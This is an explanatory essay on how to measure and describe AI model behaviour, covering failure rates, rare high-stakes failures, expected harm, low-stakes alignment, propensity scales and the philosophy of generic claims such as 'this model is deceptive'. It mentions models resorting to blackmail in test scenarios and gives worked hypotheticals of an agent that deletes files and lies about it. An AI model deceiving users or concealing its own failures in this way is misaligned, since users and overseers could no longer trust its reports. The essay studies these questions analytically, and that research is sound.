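# Typical behaviour and rare high-stakes failures in AI systems

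## What does it mean that a model usually behaves well and rarely fails?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Many can now also run code, send messages or operate other software. People who develop, regulate or use a model may want to know how it generally behaves, such as whether it is honest or careful with facts. They may also want to know whether it will ever do something seriously harmful, even once in a million conversations. A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the other, and the evidence for both is usually a rate.

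Rates are necessary because a language model can reply to the same message in different ways. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often, while at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Someone who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get one harmless answer and one harmful one.

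Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 requests for harmful help to four small open models, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the random draw). Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label over the twenty runs, though some of the changes came from the labelling model and not from the answers. This is a single-author preprint that tested only harmful requests, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages should not be generalised to other settings. Still, one answer to a prompt is weak evidence of how the model will respond to it next time.

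What a researcher wants for a single prompt is its *elicitation probability*, the probability that this prompt produces the behaviour when the software samples an answer. For a whole service one also needs the *input distribution*: the mix of prompts and situations that reach the model, each with its own probability. If D(x) is the probability that prompt x arrives and p(x) is its elicitation probability, then

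rate = sum over all prompts x of D(x) × p(x).

A shop's chatbot might give false information in 1 of 1,000 answers about deliveries and in 1 of 50 answers about refunds. If 90 per cent of messages concern deliveries and 10 per cent refunds, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.29 per cent. After Christmas, when half of the messages concern refunds, the rate more than triples to 1.05 per cent, although the chatbot has not changed.

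### The basic terms

A *rate* is the share of counted occasions on which a behaviour occurs. A bus that comes late on 3 mornings out of 60 has a lateness rate of 5 per cent. Someone has to decide what counts as late, and for AI systems a *grader*, which may be a person or another model, decides whether an output shows the behaviour.

*Prevalence* is the rate of a behaviour in actual use, as opposed to in a test. For example, the prevalence of a driver's speeding is how often they speed on ordinary trips, not how often they speed with an examiner in the car. The distinction matters for AI because developers' tests seldom resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual test material as prompts written or picked because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. An accurate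 failure rate on such prompts can still reveal little about prevalence, and the same is true of the well-known experiments in which models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios.

*Severity* is how much harm one occurrence does. A dropped cup and a kitchen fire are both household accidents, but they differ too much in severity to be counted as equivalent. A *rare failure* here is a harmful behaviour that occurs on a very small fraction of the occasions considered. Rare failures need not be severe, and many are trivial.

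The *reference class* for a rate is the set of occasions on which a specified system's behaviour is counted. A man who falls on 1 walk in 500 over the whole year may fall on 1 walk in 20 when there is ice. Both rates are correct, and which one is more useful depends on whether there is ice.

Judging a rate as high or low also requires a standard. A *fixed threshold* is a limit set without regard to how others perform. The legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, for example, stays the same even when most drivers have been drinking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives an example from aviation, where designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. A *contrast class* is the set of systems, people or conditions to which the rate is compared. A runner who is fast for her school, for instance, may be slow for a national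 team.

### How a good average hides a serious problem

Suppose a grader scores every answer from 0 to 10. Model A scores exactly 8 each time. Model B scores 8.001 each time, except that once in 100,000 messages it gives a dangerous answer, which scores 0. Model B's average is about 8.0009, so it ranks above model A by average score. The dangerous answers lower its average by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

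*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly criticises current evaluations for pooling results over people, contexts and turns of a conversation. A high average can hide harm that affects only a minority of users or occurs only in certain contexts. These failures may even be common for the people affected. If a service fails one in five users in a group that makes up a thousandth of its users, and fails no one else, its overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000.

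Developers typically train models to do well on average, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events more or less uncontrolled. If a good answer scores 1 and a bad one scores 0, removing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers raises the average by 0.00001. Removing an ordinary failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers raises it a hundred times as much, so training mostly corrects the ordinary failures. A developer can penalise the dangerous answer much more heavily, but the penalty has no effect until that answer appears in training, and at a rate of one in 100,000, most batches of 10,000 answers will not contain it.

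Then there is volume. Take a hypothetical service that handles 1 billion messages a day, and a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 messages:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 occurrences a day,

or about one every nine seconds. The volume is not far-fetched. By the middle of 2025 ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Nor is the rate, since Williams and colleagues measured one unwanted behaviour of a released model at about 35 per 100,000.

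Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. A test of 3,000 messages from the service above would contain 0.03 occurrences on average, so about 97 in 100 such tests would record none.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that, because of scale, we cannot assume the problem is practically solved once individual failures are rare enough. That warning seems right, but how serious the failures are also depends on the harm each one does. Giving out working instructions for a poison ten thousand times a day is an emergency, whereas misspelling street names that often is a nuisance.

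### Expected harm and its limits

The usual way to bring severity in is to multiply:

expected harm = rate × volume × harm per event.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that in many disciplines, the standard technical meaning of "risk" is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. Multiplying a model's risk per use by its number of uses per day gives its risk per day.

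Multiplying a failure's rate by the harm it does makes it possible to compare unlike failures. Suppose that in the service with 1 billion messages a day, 1 answer in 100 contains a small mistake that wastes a minute of the user's time. Those mistakes waste 10 million minutes, or about 167,000 hours, a day. Suppose also that 1 answer in 100 million leads a firm to wipe its records, which take 20,000 hours of work to rebuild. This happens ten times a day, so the rebuilding takes 200,000 hours in total. The second failure is a million times rarer but does more total harm, so ranking the two by rate alone would put the less harmful one first.

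But the product can mislead, for example when comparing large disasters with smaller ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 probability that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 probability that fifty people die. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so by the product the second risk is half as bad. Many people would still take special care to avoid fifty deaths at once, and they are not obviously mistaken. The product also leaves out how risk is distributed. By the product, a 0.9 probability of death for one person is slightly better than a 0.01 probability for each of a hundred people, which conflicts with a widely shared sense of fairness.

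Expected loss can be a misleading measure when harm is irreversible. Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of destroying all of the firm's records, with no backup. The expected loss is only a thousandth of the records' value per day, but the chance of losing them all within a year is about 31 per cent. Unlike an ordinary running cost, the loss would come all at once, and no later improvement to the agent would bring the records back.

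The formula also requires a number for harm per event, and often nobody has one. Engineers know from long experience how often an old component fails, but for a new type they have experts' estimates. With AI, the severity may be as uncertain as the frequency. If estimates of the harm from one act of sabotage range from 1,000 to 1 million hours of lost work, expected harm is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, however precisely the rate is measured. The harm per event may also not be constant. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* mentions systems that copy themselves, so that a single failure spreads to many others.

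An average of 10,000 occurrences a day can mean 10,000 every day, or none for 99 days and a million on the hundredth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in the same factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because one fire can destroy them all. Millions of conversations with one model are somewhat similar. They all run on the same trained network, so a new kind of prompt that spreads among users can set off the same failure in all of them.

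### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether good average behaviour is enough depends on what happens after an error. Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes when no small set of decisions matters much by itself, so only the average behaviour over long periods matters. "Long" here means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

In such a setting, developers don't have to foresee every difficult case. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly until developers retrain it on the new cases. If each decision matters little, the total harm done in these periods stays small. Christiano's formal aim is that the total shortfall against a fully aligned system should grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the most value that any single decision can lose, k is the delay (counted in decisions) before new data can influence the system,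 and T is the total number of decisions. Leaving constants aside, this limit is 100ρk after 10,000 decisions and 1,000ρk after a million, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls from ρk/100 to ρk/1,000.

The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. It also assumes that the training objective scores decisions correctly. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this type for convex problems, in which gradual improvement cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano gives reasons to expect a similar result for them but no proof.

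A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, things can gradually go badly wrong if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, because people can only correct errors they recognise.

High-stakes settings are those in which a single failure may be unacceptable. Christiano's essay *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event too bad to be accepted even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Christiano scores a learning system separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs. Combining the two into one average would let a million smooth journeys offset the pedestrian's death, which his definition does not allow.

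How much harm a model's errors can cause depends on the setting as well as the model. The same model with the same error rate may be acceptable as a writing aid and unacceptable in control of a power station. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant inside an AI company is safe. One part of the argument has to show that the assistant's error rate stays below some bound ε, and a separate part has to show that the assistant cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. The second part relies on restricting the assistant's environment. The copy that runs experiments works for perhaps twelve hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the developers then reset it. Without those restrictions, the same ε may no longer be low enough.

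### What "rarely" leaves open

Someone who hears that "this model rarely deceives its users" still needs to know which situations the claim covers, which system it describes, and what "rarely" is relative to.

How rare a failure seems depends partly on whether it is counted per message or per user. A user who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 a year. If 1 in 100,000 messages contains a deception, and the deceptions fall evenly on all users, about one such user in fourteen will meet at least one within the year. The rate can also depend on which traffic is counted. Williams and colleagues counted conversations in ChatGPT and left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and all conversations with attached files. Their figures are informative about ordinary chat, but a firm that wants an agent to work on its documents cannot assume the same rates apply.

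A model's name does not fully identify a system. Users interact with a trained network combined with a temperature setting, standing instructions from the developer, filters and perhaps tools, and any of these can change how often a behaviour occurs. When Larsen raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0 to 1 without changing the network, the share of harmful requests whose label changed between random seeds rose from 5.1 to 23.6 per cent.

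The choice of reference point can decide whether a result counts as harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proposes measuring an AI agent against a baseline value as well as the best achievable one, because an agent that falls short of the best may be merely imperfect, while one that falls below the baseline does actual damage. How we judge a rate of deception also depends on the reference point. Suppose that a model deceives in 1 of 100,000 conversations, that its predecessor did so in 2 of 100,000, and that a regulator has set a ceiling of 1 in a million. The developer can truthfully report that deception has halved, even though it is still ten times more common than the regulator allows.

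## When is a behaviour characteristic of a model?

A *characteristic behaviour* is one that supports a general claim about what a model is like, such as "this model is deceptive". People argue about whether such claims are true, even though the claims include no figure for how often the behaviour occurs. Philosophers and linguists have studied general claims about animals and everyday objects for decades, and their examples suggest that high frequency is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a behaviour to be characteristic.

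Sentences such as "tigers are striped" are *generics*. They generalise about a kind but leave open how many of its members have the property, so "ravens are black" is not a proper answer to "how many ravens are black?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives two examples of how loosely generics follow frequency. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" seems true, although fewer than 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry it. "Books are paperbacks" seems false, although more than 80 per cent of books are. The second sentence therefore can't mean that most books are paperbacks, or that some are, because both of those claims are true.

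A claim about a single model is closer to what linguists call a *habitual*, such as "Mary smokes after work", which generalises over occasions in one person's life. Many linguists analyse habituals and generics in the same way. The theories below were not developed for software, but they can therefore be applied to a model by generalising over its conversations instead of over individual mosquitoes.

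### Danger and the frequency a claim needs

Sarah-Jane Leslie (2007) points out in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind* that "tigers are striped" can be true even if some tigers have no stripes, so it cannot mean that all tigers have stripes. Her own account, as Almotahari describes it in *Generic Cognition*, gives different conditions for different properties. If the property belongs to a characteristic dimension of the kind, as laying eggs does for ducks, it is enough that some members have it. For artefacts and social kinds, the property has to be the kind's function or purpose. If the property is *striking*, some members must have it and the others must be disposed to have it. For any other property, almost all members must have it.

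Leslie explains the mosquito example by arguing that striking properties are typically dangerous ones, which people would do well to avoid. A person who waited until most mosquitoes carried the virus before accepting the generalisation would learn of the danger too late. Experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, fit this explanation. When a property was dangerous, people accepted generics about unfamiliar kinds with a smaller share of members having the property.

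Leslie also requires the exceptions to be "negative", meaning that they merely lack the property. A mosquito without the virus is a negative exception. A book that isn't a paperback is a positive one, because it is a hardback, and calling books paperbacks overlooks the hardbacks. A model's honest conversations could be either kind of exception to the claim "this model is deceptive". If the model gave someone a recipe and nothing deceptive happened, the exception looks negative. Admitting an embarrassing mistake that it could have hidden looks like a positive exception, and makes the claim seem unfair. Almotahari argues that which exceptions people treat as positive depends on what is salient in the context, so the same record of behaviour may support the claim in one discussion and not in another.

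One objection to the idea that danger lowers the required frequency comes from a rival explanation by Tessler and Goodman (2019). In their model, a listener starts with beliefs about how common a property is among comparable kinds, and a speaker uses the generic if it would move the listener's estimate closer to the truth. Almost no animals carry West Nile virus, so hearing that mosquitoes do correctly raises the estimate from nearly zero to something low but real. Similarly, if listeners expect models to deceive in 1 of 10,000 conversations, "this model is deceptive" is informative about a model that deceives in 1 of 100. On this view, danger may matter only because people expect dangerous properties to be rare. A property that was dangerous but fairly common among comparable kinds would help to distinguish the two explanations, because on Leslie's account, a low frequency would still be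 enough.

The philosopher Rachel Sterken goes further and holds that people are mistaken when they accept the sentence about mosquitoes. She also argues that the frequency a generic requires depends on the conversation. If a parent teaches a child that "cats are black", the sentence seems to be true only if all cats are black, but if a pupil says it while listing the colours cats come in, it is true if some are. Almotahari replies that many examples used in such arguments aren't about the kind. Someone sorting a recycling bin may say that green bottles have narrow necks and mean only the green bottles in that bin. Similarly, a tester who says "the model is deceptive" after a bad afternoon may mean only how the model behaved that afternoon.

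A more troubling objection is that people's readiness to accept such claims may be a bias. Leslie herself argues in *The original sin of cognition* that generalisations about dangerous properties that few members of a group have help explain some prejudiced beliefs about social groups. A few shocking cases can lead people to condemn everyone in the group. The danger may therefore explain why people accept a claim without being good evidence that it is true.

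People also infer a higher percentage from a generic than they require to accept one. In experiments by Cimpian and colleagues, participants often accepted a generic when 50, 30 or even 10 per cent of an invented kind had the property. Participants who instead read the generic and estimated the percentage gave very high figures, often 100 per cent. An engineer could call a model deceptive because of a few alarming conversations, and a reader could conclude that it lies most of the time.

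### More likely than not, or more likely than others

The linguist Ariel Cohen stays closer to the numbers and gives generics two readings. Let K be the kind and F the property. On the *absolute* reading, "Ks are F" is true if a randomly chosen K is more likely than not to be F:

P(F | K) > 0.5.

On the *relative* reading, it is true if a K is more likely to be F than a member of the alternative kinds:

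P(F | K) > P(F | alternatives to K).

"Tigers are striped" is true on the absolute reading. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true on the relative reading, because a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than an insect picked at random.

This example uses three models with invented rates of deception. Models A and C are chat assistants, and model B plays a bargaining game in which bluffing is common.

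| Model | Its rate of deception | Rivals' rate | "This model is deceptive", absolute | "This model is deceptive", relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 per cent of conversations | 0.05 per cent | False | True |
| B | 60 per cent of games | 70 per cent | True | False |
| C | 0.01 per cent of conversations | 0.05 per cent | False | False |

Model B deceives 120 times as often as model A, but only model A is deceptive on the relative reading. Model C is not deceptive on either reading, but that could be little reassurance if it deceives people about their medication. On Leslie's account, "model C is deceptive" might still be true if the model is disposed to deceive even in conversations where it doesn't.

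*Generics and Alternatives* (Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz, 2020) explains that Cohen also restricts the occasions that count. For "ducks lay eggs", Cohen considers only ducks that reproduce in some way, by eggs or live birth. This excludes males, and the majority of the remaining ducks lay eggs. If model A deceives only by concealing failed tasks, the relevant conversations are those in which it has a failed task to report. If there are 8 of these in every 1,000 conversations and it conceals the failure in 5 of them, its rate of deception over the relevant conversations is 62.5 per cent. The model is then deceptive on the absolute reading too, although only the choice of occasions has changed.

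Both readings have counterexamples. Humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals, yet "humans are autistic" doesn't seem true. The relative reading can also make a claim false for irrelevant reasons. Leslie imagines that fleas carry West Nile virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and multiply until they outnumber all other insects. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" would then be false on the relative reading, because a mosquito would be less likely to carry the virus than a random insect, even though people could still catch it from mosquitoes. Similarly, a model could stop counting as "deceptive" because competitors released more deceptive models, even if its own behaviour hadn't changed.

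In an example from Bernhard Nickel, a higher proportion of Dutch sailors than of French or German sailors are among the best in the world, but most Dutch sailors are very bad at sailing. The relative reading, which compares the Dutch with other groups, wrongly makes "Dutchmen are good sailors" true. Under the same reading, a model would count as careful if it were exceptionally careful in 10 per cent of its answers, against 5 per cent for its rivals, and careless in the rest.

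Cohen tries to exclude some bad generics with a *homogeneity* condition, which requires the probability to be high enough in every salient part of the kind. Most bees are sterile, but queens aren't, so "bees are sterile" fails. Suppose a quarter of a model's conversations are about code, and it deceives in 2 per cent of those and 0.04 per cent of the rest. Its rivals have the same mix of conversations and deceive in 0.1 and 0.05 per cent respectively. The model's overall rate is then 0.53 per cent, against about 0.06 per cent for its rivals. The model is deceptive on the relative reading, but the general claim fails the homogeneity condition because outside coding the model deceives slightly less often than its rivals. "This model is deceptive about code" would be better. The condition can also exclude good generics. "Birds fly" fails if penguins count as a salient part of the kind, so Cohen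 needs some independent reason why they don't.

Kochari and colleagues propose a causal test instead. They ask how much being a K contributes to being F once the other causes are held equal. If the Bs are the possible combinations of background causes, "Ks are F" requires

sum over all B of P(F | K, B) × P(B)

to be well above the same sum for things that are not K. Both sums use the same P(B), so neither side can gain or lose from its circumstances. Say that any chatbot deceives in 5 per cent of conversations when a business has instructed it to be pushy, and in 0.1 per cent otherwise. If 20 per cent of one model's conversations carry such instructions, and 2 per cent of its rivals' conversations do, its observed rate is 1.08 per cent against about 0.2 per cent. It appears over five times as deceptive. With the backgrounds held equal, the difference is zero, and the observed gap tells us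 about the model's customers.

### Tendencies that rarely show

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever breaks it. Fragility is a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. On the simplest analysis, the glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it. Generics can express tendencies that have never been acted on. Almotahari's example, "Orange-Crusher 2000s crush oranges", can be true even if no such machine has ever crushed an orange. AI researchers usually use the word *propensity* for a model's tendency to act in a certain way under stated conditions, as distinct from its ability to do so.

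A model can have a strong tendency to deceive and still deceive very rarely, if the situations that prompt it to deceive are rare. For example, an agent might delete a user's file by mistake in 1 of 100,000 conversations and lie about it nine times out of ten. It would then tell such lies at a rate of 0.9 per 100,000 conversations. That rate is negligible for someone who wants help with a poem, but someone about to give the agent access to an archive has reason to be alarmed by how often it lies after deleting a file.

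A disposition can exist without showing, so it is easy to claim that a model has one on little evidence. The claim is informative only if it specifies what triggers the behaviour. A glass is fragile because it breaks under a light tap. If any blow counted, however hard, a concrete wall would be fragile too, because a bulldozer can break it. Similarly, nearly any model will write something false if a user insists on it, so "disposed to deceive under some prompt" is true of almost every model and does not help tell them apart.

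The same difficulty affects Leslie's condition for striking properties, which requires the other members of the kind to be disposed to have the property. One of Almotahari's examples is "pit bulls maul children", although the overwhelming majority of pit bulls are affectionate and harmless. An owner may object that bad owners are to blame. If sufficiently cruel treatment is an allowed trigger, most pit bulls may be disposed to maul children, but so may most large dogs. Whether the sentence expresses a fact about pit bulls depends on how they behave under the treatment dogs ordinarily receive.

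The conditions under which a model is said to behave a certain way must also be recognisable before the behaviour occurs. A tester can check the claim "the model deceives when it has deleted a file without permission" by setting up that situation and observing what the model does. But the claim "the model deceives when circumstances favour deception" can't be refuted if the only sign of favourable circumstances is that the model deceived. Because a language model's answers vary from one sample to the next, the claim must also include a probability, to distinguish a model that deceives nine times in ten from one that deceives once in a thousand.

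A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, though it may survive a fall. Similarly, if a filter blocks every lie before it reaches the user, the network may still be disposed to lie, even though the product is not. Anyone who attributes a disposition to an AI system has to say whether they mean the network or the product.

### Traits as scores on a conversation

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to define and measure a model's character from its behaviour alone, without making claims about what goes on inside the model. A *trait measure* is a function that takes a set of prompts with the model's responses and returns a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A trait is a particular score. Because prompts and responses vary, the measure gives a distribution of scores. The smaller their average squared distance from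 the trait's score, the more *consistently* the model shows that trait. A *character* is a collection of such traits.

For example, the researchers drew 100 yes-or-no questions that could reveal hostility to LGBTQ people, calculated the share of hostile answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4 was the least hostile model and the most consistent, with scores that varied less than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.

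The definition captures usual behaviour well but is barely affected by rare failures. If a model deceives in 1 of 100,000 answers and is scored on samples of 100 answers, only about 1 sample in 1,000 contains a deception, and that sample still scores 99 per cent for honesty. The average squared distance from perfect honesty is 0.001 × 0.01², or one ten-millionth, so the model is consistently honest by this definition. Measured consistency also depends on sample size, because averages over more questions vary less. Models can therefore be compared fairly only on samples of the same size.

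Ward and colleagues also asked whether a trait lasts through a conversation. They call a trait *stationary* if its scores have the same distribution from one stretch of the conversation to the next. A trait is *reflective* if the model's expected score in the next stretch matches its score in the earlier one, so a stretch full of false answers leads to more false answers.

To test whether a model's harmfulness depends on earlier answers in a conversation, the researchers filled the first part with randomly chosen answers, some harmful and some harmless, and then let the model choose its own. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, meaning that it hardly depended on the earlier answers. The older model davinci tended to mirror them. GPT-3.5 was in between. Its average harmfulness barely moved, but its scores became less consistent.

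After ten answers of low truthfulness, GPT-4's average truthfulness changed little, but its scores spread out considerably, which the average alone would not show. When Ward and colleagues supplied longer runs of false answers, GPT-4's truthfulness became reflective, while the other models seemed unaffected. They suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. If they are right, a more capable model may have a less stable character in this respect.

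These experiments used multiple-choice questions and long-outdated models, so the results may not hold for current systems. They still provide an example of why the claim "GPT-4 is truthful" needed a triggering condition, since it held up after short conversations but became doubtful after long untruthful ones.

### Propensity as a position on a scale

Many tendencies can be either too strong or too weak. An investor, for example, can be too cautious or too reckless. Traditional test theory isn't designed for this, because it assumes that higher ability always makes success more likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each task an *ideal band*, a range of a tendency within which a model is likely to succeed.

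Suppose a task offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A slightly overcautious model would take the $10, and only an extremely reckless one would choose the chance of $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion, the researchers set the band's limits at −3 and 1.

Let θ be the model's position on the scale, and let l and u be the lower and upper limits of the band. The probability of success is

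P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the *logistic* curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the formula is *bilogistic* because it multiplies two of these curves. The first factor is low when the AI model has too little of the tendency, and the second is low when it has too much. The number a controls how steeply success falls at the edges. If u is infinite, too much is never a problem, so the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the standard one for an ability.

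Two adjustments make bands of different widths comparable. The first replaces a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, which makes the edges of narrow bands steeper. The second sets A to 1/σ(a′r)². Success then has probability 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5 at its limits. In the betting example with a = 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54 per cent of the time, and one at 2 about 17 per cent.

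To find θ, one gives a model many tasks with known bands and chooses the value that makes its successes and failures most probable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this for four tendencies:

- a preference for red or blue,
- risk aversion or risk seeking,
- extraversion or introversion,
- *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of pronouncing on things one doesn't know, as opposed to prudence.

They wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice tasks for each, had GPT-4.1 assign the bands, and tested twelve models. Each model answered without special instructions and under each of seven instructions, ranging from a strong push in one direction (−3) to a strong push in the other (+3).

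Without instructions, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking (−2.79), and o1 leaned towards introversion (−0.94). When models were given instructions, their measured positions followed them closely in most cases, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but for introversion the correlation was 0.12 for Nemo and 0.60 for GPT-4o. A tendency that an instruction can easily shift is hard to attribute to the model alone, because whoever writes the instructions partly determines it.

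The researchers then tested whether they could better predict a model's success on a task by considering the propensities the task calls for as well as the abilities. They measured the probability that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge) raised this probability by a little under 0.02 on average. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor and a negligible 0.0015 when it was not. So far, propensities seem to add a little information that carries over to new tasks.

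The formula rules out rare failures for a model in the middle of the band, because it assumes that such a model succeeds with a probability of exactly 1. Further from the middle, the predicted failure rate depends on the shape of a curve fitted to a few hundred answers, which are far too few to check the curve's extremes. "Ideal" also refers only to success at the task, so a tendency to manipulate could be ideal for a persuasion task but otherwise unacceptable.

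In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released a larger set of tests in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. It covers 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism, in five clusters (survival, needs, personality, influence and values). GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 tasks, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. GPT-5.1's bands matched the intended ones exactly on 30.5 per cent of the tasks and were within one level at both limits on 83.2 per cent. An error of one level can matter on a seven-level scale, because a misplaced band shifts the estimate of a model's position. Romero and colleagues state that this check does not estimate the propensities of any AI system, so the battery doesn't yet show, for instance, which models are Machiavellian.

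### Recognising a character

People who use a chatbot every day often feel they know its character without having measured anything. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) examines the remark in its title, which users make about text that sounds to them like Anthropic's model Claude. Loi argues that they may be recognising something real even if they cannot say what Claude is. Claude might be a trained network, a single conversation, or a larger system that passes messages between several networks, and few users could say where one Claude ends and another begins.

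Loi compares this with music. An experienced listener can recognise David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo. The style is real even though another guitarist can imitate it, but it is not an individual that persists from concert to concert. Similarly, a person or a rival model could write a very Claude-like answer, and Claude could write an untypical one if instructed to.

Users might recognise only something shallow, such as a handful of favourite phrases or a public stereotype of how Claude talks. Loi is interested in whether they might instead recognise a *projectible* character, an organised set of tendencies that continues into new cases and lets people predict how the model will behave in them. Such a character would remain if the favourite phrases were removed. It would show in what the model treats as important in a question and how it handles disagreement, whether the task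 is editing, technical explanation or personal advice.

Loi's argument is conditional, and he reports no experiments. Researchers would first have to show that people can recognise Claude's character when they don't know where a text comes from and the familiar phrases have been removed. The judgements would have to agree better than a suitable baseline and allow for degrees. They would also have to extend to new tasks, prompts and lengths of answer, with texts and raters not used in developing the test. Researchers would also need to specify which version of Claude they had sampled. If recognition met these conditions, Loi thinks a real character would be the best explanation. If it didn't, users might only be responding to the brand, to what they had read about Claude, or to habits of style that training gives all of one company's models.

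He also requires that the character, like any disposition, support predictions about what the model *would* do in new situations. Otherwise "character" is only another word for the pattern people have already noticed.

Users learn a model's character from what appears in almost every conversation, and most will not have seen a rare failure. For safety, it also matters whether familiarity with the model's tone helps anyone predict its rare behaviour. That is a separate empirical question, which Loi's proposed tests would not address even if they succeeded.

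### When the criteria disagree

A behaviour can seem characteristic of a model because it is prevalent, distinctive, useful for predicting what the model will do in new cases, or dangerous, and it often meets some of these criteria but not others. If nearly every chatbot praises the user's question, a model that also does this has a prevalent habit but not a distinctive one. Knowing about the habit helps a user predict the next answer but doesn't help a buyer choose between models.

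A fault shared by a whole industry can be dangerous without being distinctive of any one model. If ten models deceive equally often, none is deceptive relative to the others, but users of all ten are exposed to the deception. Distinctiveness is also a poor guide to severity, since a model can stand out as clearly for overusing semicolons as for lying unusually often.

A freak result can be dangerous without being projectible. Suppose a model once recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, and thousands of repetitions of the prompt and of similar prompts never produce it again. The event belongs in any calculation of harm, but it gives little support to a general claim about the model, because nobody can say what predictions would follow from it. By contrast, the agent that lies about deleted files does so less than once in 100,000 conversations, yet an observer who knows about the tendency can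 predict what the agent will do after the next deletion.

Of the four, projectibility has the strongest claim to be necessary. A generalisation that doesn't extend to new cases only records old ones, however frequent or shocking they were. If a rare tendency is dangerous, that is a good reason to look for it and report it, but the experiments on generics suggest that many readers will assume it is common. "This agent is deceptive" is therefore easy to misunderstand, even where it is defensible. It is safer to say that the agent deletes a file by mistake in about 1 in 100,000 conversations, and that it then lies in nine out of ten of those cases.

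## Which occasions and which system does a rate describe?

The agent that lies about deleted files does so in 0.9 per 100,000 of all conversations, and in 90 per cent of those in which it has just deleted a file. Both rates are correct, but anyone estimating how likely the agent is to lie in the next conversation has to choose between them. Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem* and have discussed it since the nineteenth century, mostly with examples from insurance, medicine and law.

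### One event in many classes

The English logician John Venn noticed that every person or event has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. An insurer estimating the probability that Alice will die within a year can look at women, people her age or people with her illnesses, and each group has its own death rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains why the insurer can't settle which rate to use by making the group very specific. If everyone in the group has to be identical to Alice, the group is empty. Any larger group includes people who differ from her, so the insurer has to decide which differences to ignore.

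The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule for this choice, as summarised by Loui (2013) in *Computing Reference Classes*, is to use the narrowest class that contains the event and has adequate statistics. Loui's example is the next game of the Mets, a baseball team. A fan knows how often the Mets win at home and how often they win at home when Dwight Gooden pitches, but has no figures for games in which Keith Hernandez also bats. By Reichenbach's rule, the fan should use the win rate for home games that Gooden pitched and ignore whether Hernandez bats.

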